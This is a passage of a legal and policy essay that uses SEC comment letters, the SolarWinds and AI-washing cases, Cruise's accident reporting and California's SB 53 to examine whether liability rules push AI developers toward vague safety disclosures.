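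It also goes against the model's prediction that a letter will do little for companies that don't receive it. They may think staff who have just questioned a competitor are likely to ask them the same thing, which raises q. However, a company can change its text without making it more specific. If it copies the paragraph that ended its competitor's review, both companies' risk factors change, but the result is new boilerplate. Publishing the correspondence makes copying easier, because lawyers can look up which wording staff accepted.

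On average, share prices do not react when the SEC releases the letters. Most comments probably deal with matters too small to move the price, and investors have often seen the revised text before the release.

### Limits of the letters

SEC staff cannot question every vague sentence. Both the number of comment letters and the number of companies receiving them fell in the year to June 2025, after two years of increases (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season*). Measures of boilerplate do not suggest a sudden improvement in company reports that would explain the drop, although one is possible. Staff still asked for detail on new subjects. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted requests for risk factors to cover how specific regulations on AI and crypto assets might affect the business.

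In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, according to *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026). Investors were worried about a bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Those concerns are financial, but enforcement staff look for violations of the law, so they again face the difficulty of proving that a vague statement is false.

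Adding specialised subjects to reviewers' work can distract them from a company's financial reporting. Mayew (2020) studied letters that asked companies about their dealings with countries the US government lists as state sponsors of terrorism. Staff who raised this subject were more likely to miss an error in the company's financial reporting and less likely to comment on its accounting. Comments on other risk factors had no such effect, so ordinary questions about boilerplate do not seem to distract reviewers. Questions about biological or cyber risks from AI would arguably be more like the terrorism questions, because they are also far from what accountants and securities lawyers know best.

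Lawyers and researchers also disagree about which text attracts a letter. In Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC*, Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, said that describing a company's own systems makes a letter less likely. Cazier, McMullin and Treu found that phrases common in a company's industry tended to attract slightly fewer letters. The official advice to be specific would be more persuasive if staff questioned standard industry language more often than unusual language.

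### Who could question AI safety reports

The SEC can send comment letters to AI developers that file with it, but only about what investors need to know. Three other public bodies have a more direct interest in safety reports: California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the European Union's AI Office.

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office also receives reports of serious safety incidents. But the law doesn't expressly allow it to return a vague summary and demand a better one. The office could still ask for more detail, and a developer might provide it to stay on good terms. Only the state's attorney general can sue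 for a penalty.

Legislators chose fairly light requirements for SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law requires less information in frameworks and transparency reports, including about testing, than an earlier, more demanding bill. A California Assembly committee analysis also describes amendments that simplified the disclosure requirements. California has yet to settle how much detail it expects. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. Published guidance on this would help, because staff who question a vague report need a standard to compare it with.

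New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its office has not yet received any reports to question. The office will be able to make rules, and one requiring companies to answer its follow-up questions in writing would come close to the SEC's system. The Department of Financial Services also has useful experience because its examiners already question banks and insurers about documents they are reluctant to discuss.

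The EU has the strongest formal power. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, can require a developer to provide technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse or that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asked Larch-4's developer for its test results and thresholds, a reply that it applied appropriate safeguards would be true but incomplete.

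However, the Commission uses this power to obtain information for itself. The AI Act protects the confidentiality of what developers submit and does not require them to add their answers to a public report. The Commission also has no duty to publish its requests or the answers, so outsiders may learn of a request only if the developer or a journalist reveals it. The spillover that Brown and colleagues found would probably be weaker, because other developers cannot easily learn from requests they never see.

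Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model failed a test could help someone misuse the model. California allows developers to remove sensitive information from their published documents if they explain why and keep the original for five years. A regulator that could read the original could check whether the developer had removed a dangerous detail or only an embarrassing one. It could then ask for a specific sentence that was safe to publish, such as one that gives the result and the threshold but not the method.

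Developers that operate in several jurisdictions might also receive conflicting questions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on how to regulate frontier AI but disagree on key definitions and on which developers and models the rules should cover. A developer could reasonably complain if regulators in New York and Brussels asked for results in different forms.

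Timing is a harder problem. SpaceX listed 49 days after its first comment letter, and had a strong reason to hurry, because it could not sell shares until the review was over. An AI developer needs no such clearance from New York, California or the EU before it releases a model. Even if staff began asking about Larch-4's wet-lab test on the day the report came out, people could use the model for weeks before the developer published a better answer.

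## SolarWinds and the penalties for generic risk warnings

For most companies, answering a comment letter takes little more than their lawyers' time. In October 2023 the SEC went much further and sued SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud over the company's published statements about its cybersecurity. The case covered both a detailed description of the company's security practices and some generic warnings about cybersecurity, so it tested how the law treats each kind of text.

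SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion updates that went to as many as 18,000 customers. SolarWinds disclosed the attack on 14 December 2020, and its shares fell about 25% in two days. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the SEC's resulting lawsuit was its first against an individual over a cybersecurity incident. The suit alleged deliberate fraud, whereas the SEC's earlier cybersecurity cases had mostly concerned negligence or poor disclosure controls.

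### The Security Statement and the risk factors

SolarWinds posted its Security Statement on its website in late 2017. In it, the company told customers that it gave employees access to sensitive data only where their jobs required it, enforced complex passwords and followed a federal security framework. In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), the SEC alleged that Brown found the company's security poor when he arrived in July 2017, and realised that SolarWinds was losing business because it had no public security policy to show customers. The SEC said he and his colleagues then posted a statement they knew was false.

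The complaint relied heavily on what employees had written to each other. In a 2018 presentation, Brown said the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". Many employees had administrator rights they did not need. The password for one server that distributed the company's software was "solarwinds123".

In the prospectus for its 2018 share offering, SolarWinds warned investors that its systems were vulnerable to hackers, malicious code, theft by employees and attacks by foreign states, and that it could lose customers after a breach. It repeated the warning in later reports. Almost any software company could have published the same warning. The SEC argued that the warning was misleading because SolarWinds knew about particular weaknesses and left them out.

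Neither text would score well on Hope and colleagues' measure, since the Security Statement also had few names, dates or numbers. But the statement described practices, so an outsider with access to the company's systems could check whether the company followed them.

### The July 2024 ruling

On 18 July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in Manhattan, let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed and dismissed nearly all the other claims. Assuming the SEC's factual allegations were true, as he had to at that stage, he found that what SolarWinds had told customers about passwords and access to data was plausibly false, and that some of it included "flat falsehoods". SolarWinds objected that it had written the statement for customers. The judge answered that investors could read the website too, and that they would care about the security of a company whose product runs inside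 its customers' networks.

The judge dismissed the claim over SolarWinds's risk factors because they described the danger bluntly, even though they didn't list the company's own weaknesses. He reasoned that more detail could help attackers and could mislead investors into thinking that risks described in less detail were less serious. Developers could make the same arguments against adding detail to safety reports.

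The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings during 2020. A Justice Department agency and the security company Palo Alto Networks had each reported suspicious activity involving Orion months before SolarWinds discovered the attack. The judge disagreed because SolarWinds had investigated both reports without finding the cause, and because its existing warning covered attacks of this kind.

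The judge rejected the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered the company's praise of its own security to be puffery. He also dismissed a claim that SolarWinds had inadequate disclosure controls. Staff had underrated how serious the two incident reports were, but the company had a system for reporting incidents to the people who wrote its filings, and two mistakes did not show that the system was defective. The SEC had alleged that Brown signed sub-certifications that senior executives relied on when certifying the company's reports. The case could have shown how much legal weight such a signature carries, but it never reached trial.

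If SolarWinds had published only its generic warnings, the judge would probably have dismissed the whole case. The SEC objected to the company's security statement because it considered the statement false, not because it was specific, and SolarWinds could have avoided the claim by describing its real practices accurately. But a company with weak security has little to gain from an accurate description, so its easiest way to avoid a similar suit is to publish no description at all.

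### The SEC drops the case

On 2 July 2025 the parties told the judge they had agreed in principle to settle, but they never completed the deal. On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that the defendants gave up almost nothing in return except any claims they might have had against the government over the litigation.

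The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says only that the agency dismissed the case "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The SEC's leadership had changed since it brought the suit, and Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* notes a sharp decline in SEC enforcement generally. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about the merits, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false.

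But shareholders had already relied on the statement in their own suit, which SolarWinds agreed to settle for $26 million in 2022.

### Four settlements over the same attack

Three months after Judge Engelmayer's ruling, the SEC penalised four technology companies that the same hackers had probably breached. Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* quotes the SEC's finding that each company "negligently minimized" the incident. The four agreed to pay almost $7 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

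| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk | Hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | Hackers had broken into its network |
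| Mimecast | $990,000 | Hackers had taken some source code and accessed some customer credentials | They had taken most of the code for some features and accessed encrypted credentials for about 31,000 customers |

Of the four companies, only Unisys and Check Point paid penalties for generic or hypothetical risk factors. Unisys also paid for inadequate disclosure controls, which partly explains its larger penalty. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed their breaches but left out damaging details. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024) reports that Avaya could recover and review only 44 of the 145 files, some of which contained passwords and security procedures. The hackers had also been monitoring the email of an employee who helped respond to security incidents.

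An SEC official said that securities law prohibits half-truths and makes no exception for risk factors, according to the agency's press release, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reposted as *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. The SEC also had to explain why the breaches mattered to investors. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC argued that all four charged companies sold technology to large businesses and governments, so news of a breach could drive customers away.

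Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements. They accused their colleagues of "playing Monday morning quarterback", or criticising with hindsight. They argued that the SEC had not shown that the missing details were material, and that it had focused too much on how the attacks happened and too little on their effect on the business. They predicted that companies would protect themselves by filling their risk factors with trivial incidents. Both were still commissioners when the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case a year later.

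Their prediction is plausible because lawyers who worry about omitting something usually add text. Their materiality objection is stronger for Mimecast, which had told investors a good deal about its breach, than for Unisys, which had described two actual intrusions as hypothetical.

The size of the penalties is also a problem. Mimecast paid only $5,000 less than Check Point, which had not told investors about its breach at all. The SEC weighs other factors in setting penalties, such as cooperation, but a lawyer comparing the two would see almost no reward for Mimecast's extra disclosure. Check Point's penalty equaled less than four hours of its 2023 revenue, which was about $2.4 billion.

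The settlements are hard to reconcile with the July ruling, which excused generic warnings. One difference is that Unisys and Check Point knew hackers had broken in, whereas SolarWinds had not yet worked out what the two reports meant. The SEC also accused the four companies only of negligence, which is easier to prove than fraud. Because the companies settled, no judge examined the SEC's reasoning.

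### When "could" is misleading

The SEC's case against Unisys rested on an established rule that describing an event as something that could happen can mislead readers if it has already happened. In 1996 a federal judge in New York compared this to telling a hiking companion to watch for a ditch when you know that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. The warning is literally true, but the companion would reasonably expect nothing worse than a ditch.

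Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost an appeal on this point in 2021. In March 2018, Google had discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had left users' private data exposed for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the bug would immediately attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which included a warning that privacy problems could damage its reputation, had not materially changed.

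The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that these reports were misleading. Google had fixed the bug by then, but the court thought the earlier exposure could still matter to investors. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

In 2023 the same court extended the rule in a case against Facebook. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook knew by the end of 2015 that the firm had misused data. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business, without saying that this access had already occurred. The full story became public in March 2018, and Facebook's shares fell sharply.

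Facebook argued that it had warned of harm to its business, and that no such harm had occurred when it published the report. Two of the three appeal judges rejected this, because readers would have taken the misuse itself to be hypothetical. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point and largely accepted Facebook's reading. The SEC had already taken the majority's view in 2019, when Facebook paid it $100 million to settle a case over the same warnings.

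The Third Circuit came closer to Facebook's position in 2017. Globus Medical, which makes spinal implants, had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales, without mentioning that it had just dropped one. The court held that the warning was not misleading because the shareholders had not shown that the loss was already hurting sales.

The two approaches would give different results for Larch-4's developer. Suppose it were a listed company whose next model, Larch-5, scored 47%, above the 40% threshold. The developer releases the model anyway and tells investors that its models "could exceed our capability thresholds, which could harm our reputation". Nobody outside the company knows the result, so its reputation is intact. The Ninth Circuit might well find the warning misleading because Larch-5 has already exceeded the threshold. A court that followed the Third Circuit could instead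 ask whether the harm to the company's reputation had begun.

The Supreme Court took Facebook's appeal and heard arguments on 6 November 2024. Sixteen days later it dismissed the case, saying only that it should not have taken it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, but courts outside the circuit do not have to follow it.

### How the rule changes the incentive to be vague

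In the illustrative model, the writer usually does better with a vague warning, but this can change when the warning would conceal a past event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the event will come to light and a court will find the vague warning misleading. The specific sentence still has a 5% chance of proving false, so with a penalty L of $1 million, the vague sentence costs $50,000 more in expected penalties. Being specific also brings a $10,000 benefit, so the writer is $60,000 better off disclosing the event. Raising the penalty to $10 million increases this advantage to $510,000, whereas for ordinary risks a higher penalty made vagueness more attractive.

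But the writer has another option:

> Some of our models have exceeded our capability thresholds, and others may do so in future.

This sentence admits the past event and is almost impossible to prove false. It is also nearly useless to a reader because it leaves out the model and the score. If its chance of proving false is the usual 0.2%, the writer is again $38,000 better off being vague. Many companies already describe cyberattacks this way, telling investors that they "have experienced, and may continue to experience" them.

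Check Point had similarly told investors, in nearly the same words it had used before the breach, that it encountered intrusions or attempted intrusions from time to time and that none had had a material effect. The SEC still imposed a $995,000 penalty. If the penalty for a generic admission were always that size, the SEC would have to catch about one in 26 companies that made one before specific disclosure became the better choice, and it has brought far fewer cases than that.

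The rule also applies only to past events. A developer that had never tested Larch-5 for a particular danger could still warn that its models might have unknown capabilities. It could also omit the 40% threshold and how close each model came to it. In 2022 the Fourth Circuit similarly upheld the dismissal of a suit brought against Marriott after hackers breached its reservation system. Marriott had told investors that protecting customer data was critical to its business, and the court reasoned that this was not a claim about how well it protected the data.

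Even so, when a risk factor says that an event "could" happen, the Ninth Circuit's rule gives investors some reason to believe that it has not happened yet, at least if the company knows that the rule applies to it. A general penalty for falsehood does not give investors that reason.

### Whether naming a security officer makes companies more candid

The SEC alarmed other security chiefs by suing Brown personally. Supporters of the suit could argue that he was well placed to prevent the problem. He knew what SolarWinds had told its customers and what its own staff had found, so he could have insisted on correcting the website. A security chief who could be sued has a strong reason to insist on such corrections, and a useful argument when the sales department wants to publish something more flattering. When the SEC announced the case, its enforcement director said the case should encourage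 companies to be open with investors about known problems.

Opponents of such lawsuits argue that they make security staff less candid inside the company. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports industry fears that the SEC would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and so lead security chiefs to stop documenting weaknesses. The complaint shows why they worried, since much of the evidence against Brown came from his own presentations and his colleagues' messages. An officer who discusses weaknesses only by telephone leaves less proof of what he knew, but engineers may then overlook those weaknesses, and the people who write the company's disclosures may never hear of them.

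Both arguments rest mainly on incentives, and there is little direct evidence of how security chiefs have behaved since the lawsuit. The July 2024 ruling suggests that the fear of written records is somewhat exaggerated. Frank internal documents supported a claim against Brown only where the company had publicly said the opposite, and they were not enough to sustain the claim over the generic risk factors.

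Hiding a problem can also be much more dangerous for an officer than recording it. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. He had kept a 2016 breach from regulators and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 under agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

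Brown's case gives an officer less reason to want a specific public report. The head of testing at Larch-4's developer could safely write an internal memo saying that the wet-lab test was too short to be reliable, as long as the company did not publicly call the test thorough. The easiest way to ensure that would be to ask the company's lawyers to remove the description of the test from the report.

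## SEC cases over exaggerated AI claims, and the Cruise accident report

SolarWinds was sued over a page it wrote to reassure customers, and AI companies have been sued over similar sales material. AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. In February 2024, SEC chair Gary Gensler warned companies against boilerplate disclosures about AI (Velikodny 2026, *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*). But when the SEC brought its first AI washing cases a month later, it penalised two companies for making false claims, not vague ones.

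### AI washing cases from 2024 to 2026

The SEC settled with Delphia and Global Predictions, both investment advisers, on 18 March 2024. It settled with Presto, which sells technology to restaurants, in January 2025 (SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025)), and with the startup GenesisAI in August 2026 (SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026)). None of the four admitted wrongdoing. The other two cases in the table are criminal prosecutions of executives, who are presumed innocent.

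| Company | What it told customers or investors | What contradicted it | Legal basis | Who was charged, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | It used clients' data "to make our artificial intelligence smarter" | It had never used the data in its investing algorithms | Investment Advisers Act | The company paid $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "[e]xpert AI-driven forecasts" | It had no such forecasts and could not show that it was first | Investment Advisers Act | The company paid $175,000 |
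| Presto | Its drive-through software "eliminat[es] human order taking" | On the original version, people entered every order | Negligent misstatements in selling securities, and no disclosure controls | The company paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances |
| Nate | Its shopping app worked "without human intervention" | Its automation rate was effectively zero | Securities fraud and wire fraud | The founder pleaded not guilty |
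| iLearningEngines | It had substantial customers and revenue | It had invented "virtually all" of them | Securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and running a financial crimes enterprise | A grand jury indicted the former chief executive and finance chief in April 2026 |
| GenesisAI | Its revenue would reach as much as $250 million by 2024, and customers were on a waitlist | Its product was still in testing until 2022, and there was no waitlist | Negligent misstatements in selling securities | The founder agreed to a $50,000 penalty and to repay $50,000 plus interest |

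Someone with the right records, such as Presto's order logs or GenesisAI's customer list, could have checked almost all of these claims, but outsiders had a much harder time. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret. Contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC also alleges that he kept engineers on standby to complete test purchases during investor demonstrations. Nate raised more than $40 million.

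That sum helps explain why these companies made specific claims. In the illustrative model, the benefit of being specific was $10,000, but a startup can raise millions by promising full automation. Few investors would pay as much for a company that "applies AI as appropriate". A company gets no comparable reward for being specific in a safety report.

Global Predictions' "expert AI-driven forecasts" was the vaguest of the claims, and a judge in a private fraud suit might have dismissed it as puffery. But a stricter rule requires investment advisers to be able to support the material claims in their advertisements, and if an adviser cannot produce the evidence, SEC examiners presume that it had no reasonable basis for the claim (Wallace, 2024, *'AI washing' meets marketing rule, as SEC fines two advisers*). An unsupported claim is therefore risky even when nobody can prove it false.

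The cases are also a skewed sample, because the SEC and prosecutors choose those they expect to win. They show that companies take a legal risk when they tell a lie that can be checked, but they are little help in estimating how often companies mislead people with language too vague to prosecute.

Prosecutors can also obtain evidence that shareholders cannot. The iLearningEngines case is mostly conventional accounting fraud at a company that sold AI, as Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out. The indictment became public on 17 April (Carrier Management, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the former chief executive's lawyers, Miller & Chevalier (2026), had announced that a judge had dismissed a shareholder suit over the company's revenue, partly because the shareholders had not adequately alleged a misstatement or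 scienter.

Penalties for individuals vary widely. GenesisAI raised over $5.3 million, and its founder agreed to pay about 2% of that. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, went to prison for a year and a day in a related accounting fraud case. Kubient had told investors that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, it had no data to support the figure. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the Saniger case as the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial instead of settling. The limits of liability for AI washing will remain uncertain until a court reaches a verdict.

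### How Presto's disclosures became more specific

Presto told investors that its software completed more than 95% of orders without intervention, but did not explain that it was counting only intervention by restaurant staff. Presto's own agents, mostly in the Philippines and India, read a transcript of what each customer had said and typed in the order. In January 2023 an executive complained internally that Presto was reporting high accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

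After Presto learned that the SEC was investigating, it corrected the record in three steps:

1. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site agents helped to "enter, review, validate and correct orders", but gave no figure. It also named the outside supplier whose technology ran the product at its largest customer.
2. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed a human agent.
3. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to a few restaurants testing a newer version. At most locations the figure was 100%. It also reported that restaurant staff did not have to intervene in 85% of orders on average, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

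By the third filing, readers had the numbers they needed to judge the product. The first correction was true but told them much less. As with the comment letters to SpaceX, the company changed its text once it knew that SEC staff were reading it, although an investigation is a much more serious threat than a letter.

Presto also had no established process for drafting or checking its SEC filings, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. Sarbanes-Oxley still required its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports, but the SEC's order named only the company.

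### Private suits and AI forecasts

*2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that shareholders filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 16 in 2025. A few of the most prominent cases are about forecasts, and companies have done well in those.

In August 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells software development tools, over its statements about its AI features. The judge found that the statements were forward-looking or puffery, partly because the company repeatedly said "we believe" and "we think". Three former employees described problems with the product, but none specified which features fell short or how.

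Tesla won in the Ninth Circuit that December. Shareholders had sued over years of optimistic statements about when its cars would drive themselves. The court held that Tesla's warnings about the technology's complexity made it harder to infer fraud from the missed deadlines. Those warnings could apply to almost any company developing AI.

But the court also relied on Tesla's precise wording in rejecting claims about safety and capability. Elon Musk had said that people drove more safely with the software's help, not that the software drove more safely than people, and the company had said that drivers still needed to pay full attention.

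### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

Cruise's senior executives knew about the dragging within hours. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had insisted on approving every video and statement that went to the media. The next day Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging and told them the car had come to a complete stop after the impact. A spokesperson said the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". That statement described a real event in some detail, but it was a half-truth because it left out the dragging that followed.

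California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise disclosed the dragging in a blog post the same day. It recalled all 950 of its cars in November. Vogt resigned, and the company fired nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce. Fortune (2024) reported that an outside investigation concluded that Cruise officials had not intentionally deceived regulators but that their first disclosures were inadequate.

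Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report that it was legally required to file. Since June 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Three authorities penalised Cruise for withholding information about the accident:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024.
- California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500.
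- The Justice Department obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The criminal settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors eventually drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. GM and Cruise told the judge in the investors' suit that the agreement did not help the investors' case (Chiem, 2024, *GM, Cruise Say DPA Has No Bearing On Securities Fraud Suit*).

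The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for GM. Losing the permits did far more damage, because it stopped Cruise from running driverless cars in the state. AI developers have no such permit, so they would not face this consequence for filing a misleading safety report.

### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

GM's shareholders sued over the first accounts of the accident and over earlier statements about the technology. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. In ruling, she assumed that the shareholders' factual allegations were true (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw).

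| Statement about Cruise's cars | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | Dismissed | The companies had explained that this meant no safety driver in the car |
| "The human out of the loop" | Plausibly false, but dismissed | The shareholders had not shown that the speaker knew how much people helped the cars |
| "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed against Cruise, Vogt and the chief operating officer | The cars plausibly failed to meet the technical definition |
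| Safer than a human driver | Dismissed | The shareholders offered no comparable facts about human drivers |

Level 4 comes from a scale published by SAE, an engineering society. A Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, and must bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The shareholders alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic or blocked emergency vehicles. Each allegation matched a requirement in the definition, so the judge could see how the Level 4 claim might be false.

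The phrase "fully driverless", which sounds at least as bold, was consistent with the allegation that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. This is because GM executives had repeatedly explained that nobody would be in the driver's seat, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators.

Executives who knew more faced more legal risk. Vogt received monthly figures on remote assistance and, according to former employees, almost nightly calls about cars that staff had to retrieve. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates, but the judge found no sign that she knew the facts that contradicted "Level 4". Requiring executives to review the test data before signing a certificate would make it harder for them to argue that they didn't know such facts.

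The judge also let the claims against Cruise and Vogt over the first accounts of the accident go forward. In February 2026 she dismissed the last claims against GM and its executives because they had not made the statements still in dispute, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, which represented GM. In May the shareholders asked to proceed as a class, Kim (2026) reported in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*.

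### The advice to use plain language

Lawyers at Cooley, which advises many technology companies, have drawn practical lessons from the ruling. In January 2026, Pao, Waxman and Piroli predicted that companies might move towards "broader, less precise descriptions" of their AI, and called this unfortunate. Advice that Pao gave in June with two other partners, Brien and Quinn, could have much the same effect. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), they wrote that "plain, nontechnical language" is safer in public statements because a plaintiff is less likely to measure it against a technical or legal definition.

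They also told companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, use terms consistently across documents, and watch for words such as "all" and "fully" that turn a general message into a testable one. For example, if a transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, the chief executive should not tell investors that the reporting covers every system built on those models.

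The advice to document claims should make them more accurate, much as the $15,000 of checks does in the illustrative model. A company that looks for evidence that its cars are Level 4 may discover that they are not. The Cruise case gives less support to the advice on wording. The judge found "the human out of the loop" plausibly false even though it is plain English. The challenge to "fully driverless" failed because the companies had said what they meant by it. Pao and colleagues write that Cruise argued the two terms were interchangeable, but the opinion attributes that argument to the shareholders.

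A lawyer could just as reasonably advise companies to define their terms and disclose the limits of their technology. Cruise could also have protected its technical claim this way, by saying that its cars aimed to meet the Level 4 definition but that remote staff still directed them up to 4% of the time. That wording is more specific than "Level 4" and much harder to attack. It would also have impressed investors less, which is presumably why a marketing department would prefer "Level 4" alone.

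The ruling on Cruise's claim to be safer than human drivers better supports the view that liability rewards vagueness. Cruise did not specify a measure of safety, and the shareholders lost because they had nothing to compare. If Cruise had published its crash rate per million miles and the human rate it was using, the shareholders could have checked both numbers.

### Whether required reports stay specific

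Pao and colleagues expect the documents companies produce under AI laws to be more specific than their public statements, because the laws prescribe what the documents must cover. If so, cautious marketing would do little harm, since anyone who wanted the details could read the required documents.

Delphia's behaviour partly fits this picture. It admitted to SEC examiners in July 2021 that it had not used clients' data, and the next month it corrected the brochure it had to file with the agency. According to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around “AI Washing”* (2024), it kept falsely telling clients in marketing emails and on social media that their data was training its algorithm. Even in the brochure, Delphia left the correction out of the summary of material changes, where a client would have looked for it.

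Cruise is a counterexample. Its report to NHTSA, a specialist regulator, was required and covered a single crash, yet it left out the most important fact. NHTSA could penalise the omission because the report was mandatory and other evidence, including video, showed what had happened. Frontier developers usually keep their evaluation logs inside the company, so a regulator might never learn what a safety report had omitted.

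A specific report also creates a new risk for the developer, because plaintiffs can compare it with the company's other statements. Suppose the chief executive of Larch-4's developer tells investors that its models are nowhere near dangerous. If the safety report says only that the company applies appropriate safeguards, the chance that a plaintiff proves the remark false might be 0.2%. If the report gives the 26% result and the 40% threshold, the plaintiff can check the remark against those figures, and the chance might rise to 2%. With a $1 million penalty, publishing the figures adds $18,000 to the company's expected costs.

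Adding this to the $23,000 that a specific sentence already costs after checking, and subtracting the $10,000 benefit, gives $31,000. The developer now prefers to publish the result only if the expected penalty for vagueness exceeds $31,000, rather than $13,000 as before. The company's lawyers could remove the extra risk by toning down the chief executive's remark or taking the numbers out of the report. If the law required the numbers, the lawyers could only tone down the remark.

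## False-statement clauses in frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish some facts that their lawyers might advise them to omit. It also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. A ban on false statements alone can encourage developers to be vague, so the law's effect depends on how much detail it requires them to publish.

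### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains two bans:

- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
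- A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own frontier AI framework.

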